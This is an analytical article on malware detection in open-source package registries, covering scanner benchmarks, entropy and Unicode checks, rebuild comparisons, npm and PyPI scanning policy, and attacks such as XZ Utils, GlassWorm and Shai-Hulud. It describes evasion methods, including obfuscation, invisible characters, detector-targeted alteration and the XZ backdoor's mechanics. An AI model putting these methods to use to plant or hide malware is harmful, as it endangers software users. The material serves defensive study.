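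Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler. Malicious packages contained an average of 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021, but only 6.8 in 2023. Earlier malware often collected the computer's name, the user's name and various settings, then sent everything out through JavaScript. Later packages might run a single command that downloads and starts another program. SAP had learned to associate malware with encoded, random-looking text, so the newer malware, which was short and plain, looked like harmless software in the features that SAP measures.

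SAP's features were poor evidence of malice. About 65% of them count files of particular types. Two features that sound more relevant, the number of dangerous words and the number of encoded strings, were higher in harmless packages than in malicious ones, perhaps because popular packages are bigger.

A single campaign can also change yearly figures. Attackers often publish the same code under many names, and Datadog reported that one group in its dataset contained more than 500 nearly identical packages. A group of that size would make up 29% of the 1,704 malicious packages in the npm benchmark for 2023, and a scanner would probably catch all or none of it. The figures for SAP and ProfMal fell in the same year, which could be because malware in general had become simpler or because both missed one large campaign.

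Repeated malicious code can also make it easy to overrate a new scanner. In the PyPI study, Guo and colleagues found only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious packages. They had randomly assigned 80% of their collection to finding patterns and 20% to testing, so copies of one attack could appear in both sets. They also tested the scanners on a newer set, collected up to July 2024, to make sure the language models had not seen the packages in training.

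| Scanner | Recall on the random 20% | Recall on newer packages |
|---|---|---|
| PyGuard | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| GuardDog | 94.4% | 68.1% |
| SocketAI | 88.1% | 80.7% |
| Cerebro | 85.9% | 57.8% |
| SAP (random forest) | 78.1% | 24.1% |

The percentages for newer packages are inexact, because the paper lists 1,097 newer malicious packages but its counts of missed packages imply that most scanners were tested on only about 850. The fall in GuardDog's recall is still too large to dismiss, and it shows that hand-written rules also become less effective over time. On npm, however, GuardDog caught 91% of the malware from 2024–25 after a dip in earlier years. Guo and colleagues attribute the recovery to updates to its rules. But they ran one fixed version on packages from every year, so the test cannot separate the effect of updates from that of attackers returning to methods the rules already covered.

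### Scanners on Linux packages

A Linux distribution is a complete operating system that maintainers assemble from thousands of packages. For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024), Vu, Dunlap and colleagues interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions after the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered. Only one distribution, Wolfi, actively scanned packages for malware. Most of the others relied on signatures and on rebuilding packages to check that the result matched the source code. Their maintainers doubted that scanning was worthwhile and did not know who would review the alerts.

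The team's tests largely support those doubts. It ran the scanners on 30 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems (Ruby's registry), and on the source code of more than 1,800 Wolfi packages, which it assumed to be harmless. It counted a package as flagged if a scanner raised even one alert. OSSGadget's backdoor detector caught 29 of the 30 malicious packages but also flagged 59% of the Wolfi projects it could process. Packj caught 18 of 29 and flagged 67%.

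Malcontent, the scanner that Wolfi uses, caught 16 of 30 and flagged half of the harmless projects. Three of the study's authors work for Chainguard, which develops both Wolfi and Malcontent, so a bias against the scanner seems unlikely. Only VirusTotal, an online service that passes files to nearly 90 commercial scanners, combined reasonable recall with few false alarms. It caught 22 of 30 and flagged 3% of the harmless projects.

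VirusTotal did worse on malicious code that the researchers had inserted into ordinary projects. It caught 21 of 30 such projects as source code, but only 9 of 30 after the team turned them into installable packages. The samples are small, so these figures are rough. For example, a result of 22 out of 30 is compatible with a true recall of about 56% to 86%.

Unlike this test, Wolfi compares Malcontent's alerts for a new version with those for the previous one, and a person reviews any new serious alert before the update goes out. Vu and colleagues imitated this with ten Go projects, inserting malware into one of five successive versions of each. Malcontent raised a new alert for four of the ten malicious updates and for eight of the 30 other version changes. Capslock, a Google tool that lists the sensitive operations a Go package can perform, caught six of the ten malicious updates but raised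 alerts for 12 of the 30 other changes. Comparing versions removes alerts about things a package has always done, but a harmless update can also add a new capability and trigger an alert.

### What the collections leave out

Somebody either found each malicious package in these collections or made it for the test. Recall measured on them is the share of such malware that a scanner catches, and nobody knows how it relates to the share of all malware that the scanner would catch. Undiscovered attacks are unlikely to resemble those in the collections, because whatever helped them escape notice might also help them escape a scanner. A Microsoft engineer found the XZ Utils backdoor by chance while debugging. If the backdoor had stayed hidden, it would not be in any collection, and missing it would not lower a scanner's measured recall.

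Existing collections also shape the scanners. Zahan and colleagues tested 39 rules that other researchers had written to detect malicious npm packages. The rules caught 97% of the malware, which Zahan and colleagues considered unsurprising because the other researchers had used the same dataset of past malware. The result shows that the rules detect known attacks well, but gives little idea of how well they would detect new ones.

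The proportion of malware is also unrealistically high. Nearly half of the packages in the npm benchmark are malicious, whereas *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found about one in a thousand on PyPI. Even on the example day at npm, when one package in a hundred is malicious, IntelGuard's measured error rates would give it a precision of 39%, compared with 98% on the benchmark.

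## Signs of concealment in code changes

The scanners in the last section examine whole packages. A check can also run on the diff of a single change, where a strange string is easier to spot than among thousands of ordinary ones. Many such checks look for signs that someone has made it hard to see what the code does, rather than for malicious behaviour such as stealing files.

| Sign in the diff | Why an attack may produce it | Harmless changes that also produce it |
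|---|---|---|
| Unusually random text | An encoded or encrypted program looks random | File hashes, certificates, images stored as text |
| Decoding followed by execution | A hidden program has to become readable before it can run | Plug-in loaders, self-extracting installers |
| Invisible or direction-changing characters | The code on screen differs from the code that runs | Arabic and Hebrew text, some emoji |
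| New binary file | Reviewers cannot read it as text | Images, fonts, test data, compiled components |
| Minified code, with spaces removed and names shortened | Few reviewers will read it | Browser libraries in their release form |
| New network or process access | Theft needs a connection, and many attacks start another program | Update checks, build tools, tests |

Harmless binary components are common. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) found binary components in 1,731 of 12,180 releases of popular PyPI packages (14%).

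One attack can show several signs. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a small Python program that the security company SafeDep found in 375 public repositories. The attackers hid it in a utility package or in `conftest.py`, a file that a popular testing tool loads automatically. The program reads a transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, decodes its data as JavaScript and runs the result. The harmful JavaScript is never in the repository, so searching there for random text would find little. But the decoding and execution are visible in the diff, and a test file rarely needs to contact a blockchain and start another program.

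The PolinRider campaign has put obfuscated malware in files named as fonts. Checking the first few bytes can catch a crude fake, because each font format begins with a fixed signature. This check would not find data hidden in a valid file, and the XZ Utils backdoor was hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data. The PolinRider attackers also use stolen credentials to force-push, overwriting a repository's history with their own version. A check that runs only on pull requests does not examine such a change.

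### Measuring randomness

Checks for random text usually compute Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

```
H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. The result is in bits per character. Entropy is 0 for a string that repeats one letter and log₂ k, the maximum for k characters, for a string that uses k different characters equally often.

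Take the line `send the files to backup.example.com`, which is 36 characters long. The letter e occurs five times and the space four times. Nine other characters occur twice each, and another nine occur once each:

```
H = 5/36 × log₂(36/5) + 4/36 × log₂(36/4)
    + 9 × 2/36 × log₂(36/2) + 9 × 1/36 × log₂(36)
  = 0.396 + 0.352 + 2.085 + 1.292
  = 4.125
```

Hexadecimal notation represents each of these characters as two digits from a set of 16 (0–9 and a–f). Base64 turns every three characters into four from a set of 64. Both hide the meaning from a casual reader, but their outputs have very different entropies.

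| Form | String | Entropy | Maximum for this character set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | `send the files to backup.example.com` | 4.13 | 6.57 |
| Hexadecimal | `73656e64207468652066696c657320746f206261636b75702e6578616d706c652e636f6d` | 3.31 | 4 |
| Base64 | `c2VuZCB0aGUgZmlsZXMgdG8gYmFja3VwLmV4YW1wbGUuY29t` | 4.78 | 6 |

A threshold of 4.5 bits catches the Base64 string and passes the other two. Hexadecimal text cannot exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however random it is, so any threshold above 4 misses all of it. A single threshold low enough to catch this hexadecimal string would also flag the readable line, which has higher entropy.

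A scanner can instead recognise hexadecimal strings by their characters and apply a separate, lower threshold to them. It will then flag file hashes, which look random by design. A routine update to a project's dependencies may add hundreds of hashes to its lock file, which records the exact versions in use.

Entropy also ignores the order of characters, so shuffling the readable line into gibberish leaves its entropy at 4.125. Short strings cannot score high, because the entropy of a 16-character string is at most 4 bits per character, even if every character is different. Entropy is therefore more useful as one clue among many. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* combines the average, spread, upper quartile and maximum of the string entropies in a package with hundreds of other features, such as the number of web addresses and the number of calls to sensitive functions.

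### Characters that reviewers cannot see

Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes characters that change the direction of text. Writers need them when Arabic or Hebrew appears in an English sentence. Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Trojan Source*, showed that these characters can make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A reviewer may then mistake a comment for active code, or active code for a comment. The attack worked in all 12 programming languages they tried.

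Banning the characters would stop this, but it would also block legitimate comments in right-to-left languages. Boucher and Anderson suggested a narrower rule, which rejects a direction change only if it does not end within the same comment or piece of quoted text. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for violations and found 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false positives, such as badly formed text in right-to-left languages or characters that programming tools had probably inserted by mistake. Although this precision is very poor, the search raised fewer than eight alarms per million commits, so a project could check every one.

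Several compilers and editors now warn about bidirectional Unicode text. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) tells users that they can ignore the warning if the characters are intentional and well formed, so the reviewer must judge intent. In May 2025, GitHub added a broader warning for hidden characters and noted that AI systems in particular may interpret a file differently from how it appears (GitHub, 2025).

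Look-alike letters need a different check because they are visible. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, describes a test of his project in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). A contributor submitted a large clean-up that also replaced one letter of a web address with an identical-looking Unicode character. No reviewer or automated check caught it. GitHub's display marked the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked the same.

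The curl project now rejects every character outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols, except for a short list of permitted characters and files. This was practical because curl's files were already almost entirely ASCII, and the team replaced the remaining non-ASCII characters in its test files with codes that stand for them. A project with messages in 30 languages would need a much longer list of exceptions.

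In March 2026 a campaign called GlassWorm used invisible characters to hide malware in hundreds of open-source components. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* reports that the campaign reached two previously clean packages with about 135,000 downloads a month. The attackers encoded a program in characters that display as nothing and put it inside what looked like an empty string. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, describes the surrounding changes as realistic documentation edits, version updates and small bug fixes in each project's style, and suspects that the attackers used AI to write them.

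Invisible text does not run by itself, so each infected file also needed visible code to decode the hidden program and execute it. Makari found at least 151 affected repositories by searching for that decoder.

### Comparing a package with its source

An attacker who steals a publishing credential can bypass the repository and upload a package containing code that no reviewer has seen, so checks on the project's diffs find nothing. A checker can instead compare the published package with its public source. The simplest method is to look for files in the package that have no identical copy in the repository. *SoK* (2025), a survey of reproducibility in software packages, calls these phantom files. A more thorough method is to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the published version.

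Harmless packages often fail both tests because build tools compile and minify code, generate new files and record the build time. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) found that some Java packages contained source files that were not in their repositories, including files that only hold version information.

Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, counted a rebuilt package as matching the published one if the two were identical byte for byte, contained identical files but differed in timestamps or compression, or differed only in parts that never run, such as documentation. Even with this tolerance, between about 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. A checker also has to find the source code, and between 15% and 42% of packages had no valid link to a repository.

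Dietrich and White tested two rebuilding tools on popular Python releases without binary components. The tools rebuilt 68% and 57% of them, but only 15% and 19% of the rebuilt packages were byte-for-byte identical to the published ones. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences with a known harmless explanation. It accepted 60% and 79% of the rebuilds that used the same source as the original. Even with the better tool, about a fifth of these presumably harmless packages would still raise an alarm.

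A match between a package and its source repository is stronger evidence than a mismatch, but it shows only that the package came from that source. The GlassWorm code was in the repositories, so a package built from one of them would match. The comparison must also include the dependency list, because the axios attack came in through a new dependency.

### How much malware hides itself

Guo and colleagues searched the malicious packages in their npm benchmark for eight kinds of evasion. They used 53 pattern rules, and an expert reviewed every match. They found no evasion in 80.3% of the packages. They think attackers had little reason to evade detection because npm did not scan packages before publication. The true share of malicious packages without evasion is probably lower, because the rules may have missed some evasion and undiscovered malware may use it more often.

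Encoding appeared in 19.3% of npm malware from 2020 or earlier, but in only 2.3% of npm malware from 2024–25. It seems to be more common on PyPI, where the detector in *One Detector Fits All* found 92 malicious packages in spring 2025, 40 of which contained encoded text. However, that detector uses signs of obfuscation as features, so it may be better at finding obfuscated packages than plain ones.

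Encoded text is also common in harmless software, and SAP's count of Base64 strings was higher in the benchmark's harmless packages than in its malicious ones. The count would be a stronger sign of concealment in a diff, because a long encoded string is out of place in a two-line bug fix, however large the project is.

Packages with two or three evasion techniques escaped more tools than packages with one, but those with four or more triggered the most tools. Guo and colleagues explain that heavy obfuscation leaves its own traces, such as random text, strange program structure and bulky decoding routines.

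Some scanners appear to resist evasion only because they flag nearly everything. Packj's static mode caught 86% of the malicious packages with obfuscated strings, while SAP's two weaker versions and Cerebro caught 27% or less. Guo and colleagues credit Packj's result to its focus on sensitive calls, which remain when someone renames the variables. But this mode flags harmless packages just as often, so its flag is almost no evidence that an obfuscated package is malicious. OSSGadget and IntelGuard both caught about 81% on average across the eight techniques, but only IntelGuard's result is impressive, because OSSGadget also flags most harmless packages.

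### Training a detector on altered malware

These figures describe evasion that was not necessarily aimed at a particular scanner. *One Detector Fits All* tested a harder case, in which someone alters malware specifically to get past one detector. The study trained a detector, made up of many decision trees, on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. A program written for the study then disguised the text and structure of the malicious packages without changing what the code did. It tried many alterations and kept those that lowered the detector's score.

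At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless packages, the detector caught 95.3% of the original malware and 24.3% of the altered malware. The team then added altered packages, labelled as malicious, to the training examples, a method called adversarial training. The retrained detector caught 86.8% of a new set of altered packages generated to evade it, and still caught about 95% of the original malware. But the new packages were altered in the same ways as the training examples, so the result does not show how well the detector would handle other kinds of alteration.

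The gain was much smaller on real packages. The team ran the detectors on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days, including 354 known to be malicious.

| Altered packages used in training | Malware found | Obfuscated | Plain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 59 | 183 | 1,210 |
| 20% of them | 246 | 65 | 181 | 1,210 |
| All of them | 146 | not given | not given | 1,219 |

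False alarms barely changed because the team had fixed the false-positive rate at 1% for every version, so any harm from the training could appear only as missed malware. When the training included 20% of the altered packages, the detector missed a net two more plain malicious packages but caught six more obfuscated ones. When it included all of them, recall fell from 68% to 41%. The researchers suggest that a detector can adapt too closely to obfuscated malware and get worse at recognising plain malware, which is more common.

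The team tried ten proportions of altered packages, and only one, 20%, beat the original detector. The team chose 20% because it did best on this same feed, so its lead of four packages could be luck. Results from a second feed of 91,949 releases are somewhat reassuring. The detector with adversarial training found 153 of that feed's 216 malicious packages and the one without it found 147, with slightly fewer false alarms. Adding real packages from the first feed to the training examples helped more, raising the total from 147 to 167. Both measures together raised it to 180.

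In *MalGuard* (2025), researchers added files from up to three harmless packages to each malicious one. Their detector lost some accuracy, although the malicious code was unchanged. Such padding can dilute statistics about a whole package, but it does not affect a check that examines each string or function separately.

### Plainly written attacks

Checks for concealment make it harder to slip an encoded program, invisible text or a fake font into a project. An attacker can avoid these checks by keeping the harmful code elsewhere, but must then add something visible to fetch and run it. The attacker can also write the attack in plain code, which any reviewer can read.

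Undisguised malicious code passes these checks because it has nothing for them to find. The thief's program from the first section contains no encoded text, odd characters or binary files. Its only sign is new network access, which a backup tool also has. Real attacks have moved in this direction. Guo and colleagues found that 12.6% of the npm malware from 2024–25 made only one or two calls to sensitive functions, up from 5.1% in 2021, and about half of those packages only ran a single system command.

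An attack that removes a permission check can work without any hidden code. The diff may contain only deleted lines, so a check on added text has nothing to examine. A package built from the weakened code will also match its source, so comparing the two will not reveal the attack.

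## Scanners in use at package registries

Every published package passes through a registry, so a good scanner there could protect all of the registry's users. PyPI introduced one in February 2020, with funding from Facebook Research. The Python Software Foundation's *An Update on PyPI Funded Work* (2020) describes a system that could run checks on a schedule or whenever someone created a project or uploaded a file. Only PyPI's moderators and administrators saw the results, and the system took no action on its own. The administrators turned the checks off two years later.

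### Why PyPI gave up its checks

The main check read only `setup.py`, a file that can run code when someone installs a Python package. Of its four rules, two looked for code that starts other programs, one for code that contacts the network, and one for metaprogramming, which is code that generates or alters other code. Chainguard's *Taming bad Python packages* also lists a check for suspicious changes of ownership, but the company tested only the `setup.py` rules.

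Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, ran these rules on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. They counted a package as flagged if it triggered at least one alert.

| Packages | Flagged when reading `setup.py` | Flagged when reading all Python files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58.9% | 85.7% |
| Popular | 33.2% | 94.2% |
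| Random | 14.9% | 67.8% |

When applied to every Python file, the rules flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* suggests that the rules detect behaviour that is odd in an installation file but normal elsewhere in a program.

Requiring several alerts before flagging a package did not help. No malicious package raised more than three alerts in `setup.py`, while one harmless package raised 45. A threshold of four would have missed all the malware and still produced false alarms. The network rule was the most useful of the four rules. The rules about starting other programs raised alerts about equally often on malicious and harmless packages.

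Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. At its false-positive rate for random packages, the check would flag nearly 3,000 harmless releases a week, along with about 12 of the 20 malicious ones. Reviewing these at one a minute would take 50 hours. The administrators were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and they already spent that time on the 20 packages they removed.

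These figures come from interviews with only three people, two from PyPI and one academic, but fewer than ten people worked on malware scanning at PyPI. The interviewees wanted a false-positive rate of practically zero. Vu and colleagues put the limit at 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks, for a scan after publication, and lower for a scan that blocks packages. The administrators were much more relaxed about missed malware. They believed a skilled attacker could always get past a scanner, and that many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from automated copying. They wanted a scanner only to catch the steady stream of crude attacks.

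Outside security companies and independent researchers went on scanning PyPI with their own tools, sorted through the false alarms and reported the malware they found in return for publicity. A researcher may put up with a 15% false-positive rate that would overwhelm a volunteer administrator. PyPI's administrators were wary of paying for reports, since someone might plant malware and then claim to have found it. PyPI has since added a quarantine that lets administrators stop users from easily installing a suspect project (PyPI, 2024).

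Newer scanners come closer to what the administrators wanted. *MalGuard* tested its detector on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test demos and six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. That is less than one false alarm a day, but the false-positive rate of about 0.05% is still about 50 times the administrators' limit. Reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so the test does not show how much malware the detector missed.

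### How rare malware swamps npm's reviewers

npm kept scanning. In April 2026 GitHub said that it scanned every version of every npm package, and that a person confirmed each detection before it acted. With over 30,000 packages published a day, it explained, even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. Once staff confirm a report of malware, npm removes the package, puts a placeholder under its name and publishes an advisory. GitHub had also done some blocking by then. Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that, after a wave of attacks in 2025, the company removed 500 packages and blocked others that contained traces of the known malware.

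The share of alarms that are correct depends on the scanner's error rates and on how common malware is:

```
precision = recall × base rate
            / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))
```

On Guo and colleagues' benchmark, GuardDog had a recall of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. IntelGuard's were 93.8% and about 1.5%. The table applies those rates to three streams, the first being the earlier example of a day at npm.

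| Stream | Scanner | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 packages, 300 malicious | GuardDog | 270 | 730 | 27% |
| | IntelGuard | 281 | 440 | 39% |
| 30,000 packages, 18 malicious | GuardDog | 16 | 736 | 2% |
| | IntelGuard | 17 | 444 | 4% |
| 100,000 commits, 1 malicious | GuardDog | 0.9 | 2,456 | 0.04% |
| | IntelGuard | 0.9 | 1,482 | 0.06% |

The second stream is there because nobody outside GitHub can be sure of the base rate. GitHub mentions hundreds of malicious packages a day, but its Advisory Database recorded just over 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day, according to Cyber Security News. The two figures may count different things, since one advisory can cover many malicious versions of a package. The choice of base rate matters because with 18 malicious packages a day, GuardDog would raise about 45 false alarms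 for every correct one.

The review burden is even greater for commits. A project or company that scanned 100,000 commits, one of them malicious, with GuardDog's error rates would have to read about 2,457 of them for a 90% chance that the malicious one was included. At a minute each, that would take 41 hours, and the reader would still have to recognise the malicious commit. This estimate assumes that one commit in 100,000 is malicious and that package scanners' error rates apply to commits. A somewhat better scanner would not change the result much.

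For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate must roughly equal the recall multiplied by the base rate. With 90% recall, that is 0.9% for the first stream and 0.0009% for the commits. A check can achieve a rate that low if it looks for something very specific. GitHub's search for badly formed direction-changing characters flagged an even smaller share of commits, but it would find only one kind of attack.

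The benchmark rates may not hold on a real registry either, because the benchmark's harmless packages were the most popular ones on npm. PyPI's check flagged popular packages more than twice as often as random ones, which suggests that a benchmark of popular packages overstates false alarms. GuardDog's results suggest the opposite. *DONAPI* (2024), a paper on another npm scanner, ran GuardDog on 420,395 packages from a single month. GuardDog flagged 49,070 of them, or 11.7%, which is nearly five times its false-positive rate on the benchmark.

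The gap may come from how GuardDog treats install scripts. In a separate test by the same researchers, 972 of GuardDog's 1,052 correct detections were based only on the package having a field that lists its scripts. The researchers probably used an older version of GuardDog than Guo and colleagues did. A scanner that flagged 11.7% of the packages on the example day would raise about 3,500 alarms. Even if it caught all 300 malicious packages, fewer than 9% of those alarms would be correct.

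### Scanning before publication

In July 2026 GitHub moved npm's scan ahead of publication. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* says a new version usually becomes available after about five minutes, though the scan can take 15 minutes or more. After the scan, npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. If npm blocks a package, the publisher may receive a notice with an option to appeal, and npm may also act against the account.

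If the scanner catches a package now, nobody installs it. Under the old system, people could install a malicious package while npm's staff were still confirming the detection. But a false alarm can now delay a publisher's release, perhaps one that fixes a serious vulnerability. Before, it took up some of a reviewer's time, and the publisher might never have heard of it.

Security tools are especially likely to cause false alarms, because a program that tests a company's defences may do much of what real malware does. npm permits such "dual-use" packages but now requires their maintainers to declare them, with a field in the package's metadata and a text file that explains what the package does and why. npm (2026) explains that it requires this because people often install packages automatically, as dependencies of dependencies, without looking at them. The declaration helps npm tell a security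 tool from malware without manually reviewing every release.

Declaring a package does not guarantee publication and may lead to extra scanning. Its maintainer must also confirm a release with two-factor authentication, so an attacker who steals only an automated publishing token can't release a new version.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts that it will catch more malware. The site, which documents malicious packages, argues that npm has only moved its existing scanner to run before publication, and that this scanner missed plenty of malware. GitHub has not said whether the scanner itself changed. It also has not published the scanner's recall, its false-positive rate or how long appeals typically take, so outsiders cannot check whether the new system detects malware better or only acts sooner.

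OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction between a five-minute scan and GitHub's statement in April that a person confirmed every detection. It concludes that npm must now block packages automatically, which risks the disruption GitHub had warned about. That is probably right for some packages, but npm can also hold packages for manual review, so it could automatically block only the clearest cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. The number of packages in each group is not public.

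The critics also worry that the five minutes leave little time to run a package and watch it, so delayed attacks would pass. The scan would also miss malicious files that are in the project's repository but not in the package. OpenSourceMalware adds the case of a package that starts clean and turns malicious in an update three weeks later, but this objection seems weaker because npm scans the update as well.

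npm's dual-use rule can be useful even if attackers never declare their packages. If most legitimate security tools carry a declaration, an undeclared package that behaves like a security tool deserves more suspicion. OpenSourceMalware points out that the paperwork therefore falls on honest researchers, since no attacker will volunteer a declaration. The site is mistaken that a declaration is permanent, because npm's policy lets its staff approve a removal.

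The criticism that npm's policy is vague is stronger. Bug hunters often publish harmless packages under the same names as a company's internal ones, to show that the company's computers would install them. The policy does not make clear whether these packages count as dual-use, and a researcher who guesses wrong could lose an account.

GitHub has never presented scanning as sufficient. In a July 2026 post about its other changes to npm and its build service, GitHub wrote that supply-chain attacks exploit several weaknesses in sequence and that no single security capability can stop them. It said it aims to block the most important steps in these attacks, for example with cooldowns and an extra approval before release.

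### The worm that npm had seen before

On 7 September 2026, less than six weeks after the announcement, four packages containing a known worm (malware that spreads by itself) appeared on npm. The worm, from the Shai-Hulud family, starts from a `preinstall` script, searches the victim's machine for npm publishing tokens and uses them to release infected versions of other packages.

Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the security company Aikido recognised the file, which had the same hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) as the worm in an attack 111 days earlier. In that attack, someone used a maintainer's compromised account to publish 639 malicious versions of the @antv packages in an hour. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido accepted that scanners will not catch everything, but thought a worm with a public hash and months of published analysis should not have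 got through.

Corgea (2026), another security company, took the times from npm's records. All four packages went up within two seconds of each other at 09:25 UTC, and npm replaced them with placeholders at about 13:50. They were available for over four hours, long enough for automated builds to install them.

To recognise an exact copy, a scanner only has to compute a hash and look it up, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no judgement about intent. The usual difficulties of detection therefore do not apply here, and the most likely explanations are organisational or technical. Perhaps nobody had added the hash to npm's scanner, the scan failed on these packages, or it raised an alarm that did not stop publication.

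Corgea argues that if an exact copy got through, a slightly altered one could too. That follows if npm had no rule for this worm, but not if the scan failed to run that morning. The scanner's recall also can't be estimated from one miss, because npm may have blocked a hundred other copies of the worm that outsiders would never have seen.

### Dependabot's false alarms

GitHub launched malware alerts in its Dependabot tool on 15 June 2022 (GitHub, 2022). Although Dependabot only looks up dependencies in a published list, it produced so many false alarms that GitHub paused the alerts about two weeks later.

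According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022), most of the disputed alerts concerned substitution attacks. If a company keeps a package called `acme-billing` in its private registry, an attacker can publish a malicious package with the same name on npm, hoping the company's computers will fetch the wrong one. After npm removed the malicious package and an advisory appeared, Dependabot would find `acme-billing` among the company's dependencies and raise an alert, because it did not check which registry the project used. The alert showed that someone had targeted the company, but it required no urgent action because the malware was already gone.

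GitHub brought the alerts back for npm in March 2026, for users who turn them on. By default, it now sends an alert only if the advisory concerns particular malicious versions rather than a whole package. This should remove most of the false alarms, since a package created for a substitution attack is usually malicious from its first version. Unless the user changes the setting, the default would also silence alerts about packages with misspelled names, which are malicious throughout too. GitHub warns that shared names can still cause some false alarms.

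In July 2026, GitHub expanded Dependabot's list of malicious packages by importing reports from a public collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), according to *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026). The alerts now cover eight package ecosystems, including PyPI.

GitHub staff don't review each imported report before it can trigger an alert. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* argues that a review queue lasting days would help an attacker who is already stealing credentials. The collection contains mistakes, and it has a folder for reports that its maintainers have withdrawn. GitHub therefore stops an import if it would create more advisories than a set limit, and can undo a whole batch at once. A false report also does less harm than a false block at npm, because it sends developers an unnecessary alert but doesn't stop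 anyone from publishing.

### What a count of catches leaves out

Registries and security companies often report how many malicious packages they have found. These counts don't measure how well a scanner works, because recall also depends on how many packages it missed. A scanner that finds 270 malicious packages in a day has a recall of 90% if there were 300, and 9% if there were 3,000. npm malware advisories rose from roughly 6,200 in the year to May 2025 to over 6,500 in the year to May 2026. Attackers may have published more malware, npm may have become better at finding it, or both.

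Some malware stays undetected for a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023 and came to public notice in October 2026. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that some of the packages still had no advisory even then, so a tool that relies on advisories would not have warned about them. The 40,000 downloads overstate the number of victims, because automated systems that copy the registry also download packages.

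The direct way to estimate what a scanner misses is to review a random sample of the packages it passed. On the example day, GuardDog would pass about 29,000 packages, 30 of them malicious, so a reviewer would have to read nearly a thousand on average to find a malicious one.

Comparing two scanners is an easier way to estimate how much malware they miss. Suppose one finds 200 malicious packages, another finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. The second scanner found half of what the first one found. If it also finds half of all malware, the total is 300, and 50 packages escaped both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. But the method assumes that the two scanners miss packages independently of each other. If neither can detect malware that downloads its harmful part later, the estimate leaves out all such malware.

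Public malware lists are not independent of each other. When GitHub tested its import from the OpenSSF collection, it found that more than half of the new npm reports each month had come from GitHub's own advisories. A large overlap between the two lists is therefore little help in estimating how much malware both have missed.

A registry could also let outsiders submit harmless test packages that imitate malware, and publish the share its scanner catches. OpenSourceMalware has asked GitHub for an approved way to test npm's detection and for a regular report of what npm blocks. The report would be another count of catches, although the number of successful appeals would give some idea of how many blocks were false alarms.

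## How recent attacks got in and who noticed

Five attacks that came to light between 2024 and 2026 differ widely in how they got in, how long they lasted and what gave them away. A count of detections doesn't show these details.

### XZ Utils: a delay at login

Nearly every Linux system uses XZ Utils to compress and decompress files. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to its maintainer, Lasse Collin. The next year, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Investigators suspect the same attacker ran those accounts. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was soon making releases.

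Version 5.6.0, which Jia Tan released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor in two parts. The harmful program was in the public repository, scrambled inside two files that looked like test data. The instruction to unpack it was in a build script, which Jia Tan altered only in the archive that Linux distributions download to build their packages. Software built straight from the repository did not contain the backdoor. On some distributions, the unpacked program ended up inside the remote login server, where it let the holder of one private key run commands without logging in.

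A careful reviewer could have asked why the project needed the two new test files, since no test in version 5.6.0 used them. But their random-looking bytes were not suspicious in themselves, because a decompressor needs corrupt files to test against. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the altered build script, but such archives routinely contain generated scripts that are missing from the repository, and the altered script had the name of a standard one.

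Jia Tan also sabotaged a security feature in plain view. One build file compiles a small test program to check whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Jia Tan added a stray full stop to the test program, so it never compiled. The build then treated Landlock as unavailable and left it out. A reviewer who spotted the full stop in the diff would probably have taken it for a typo.

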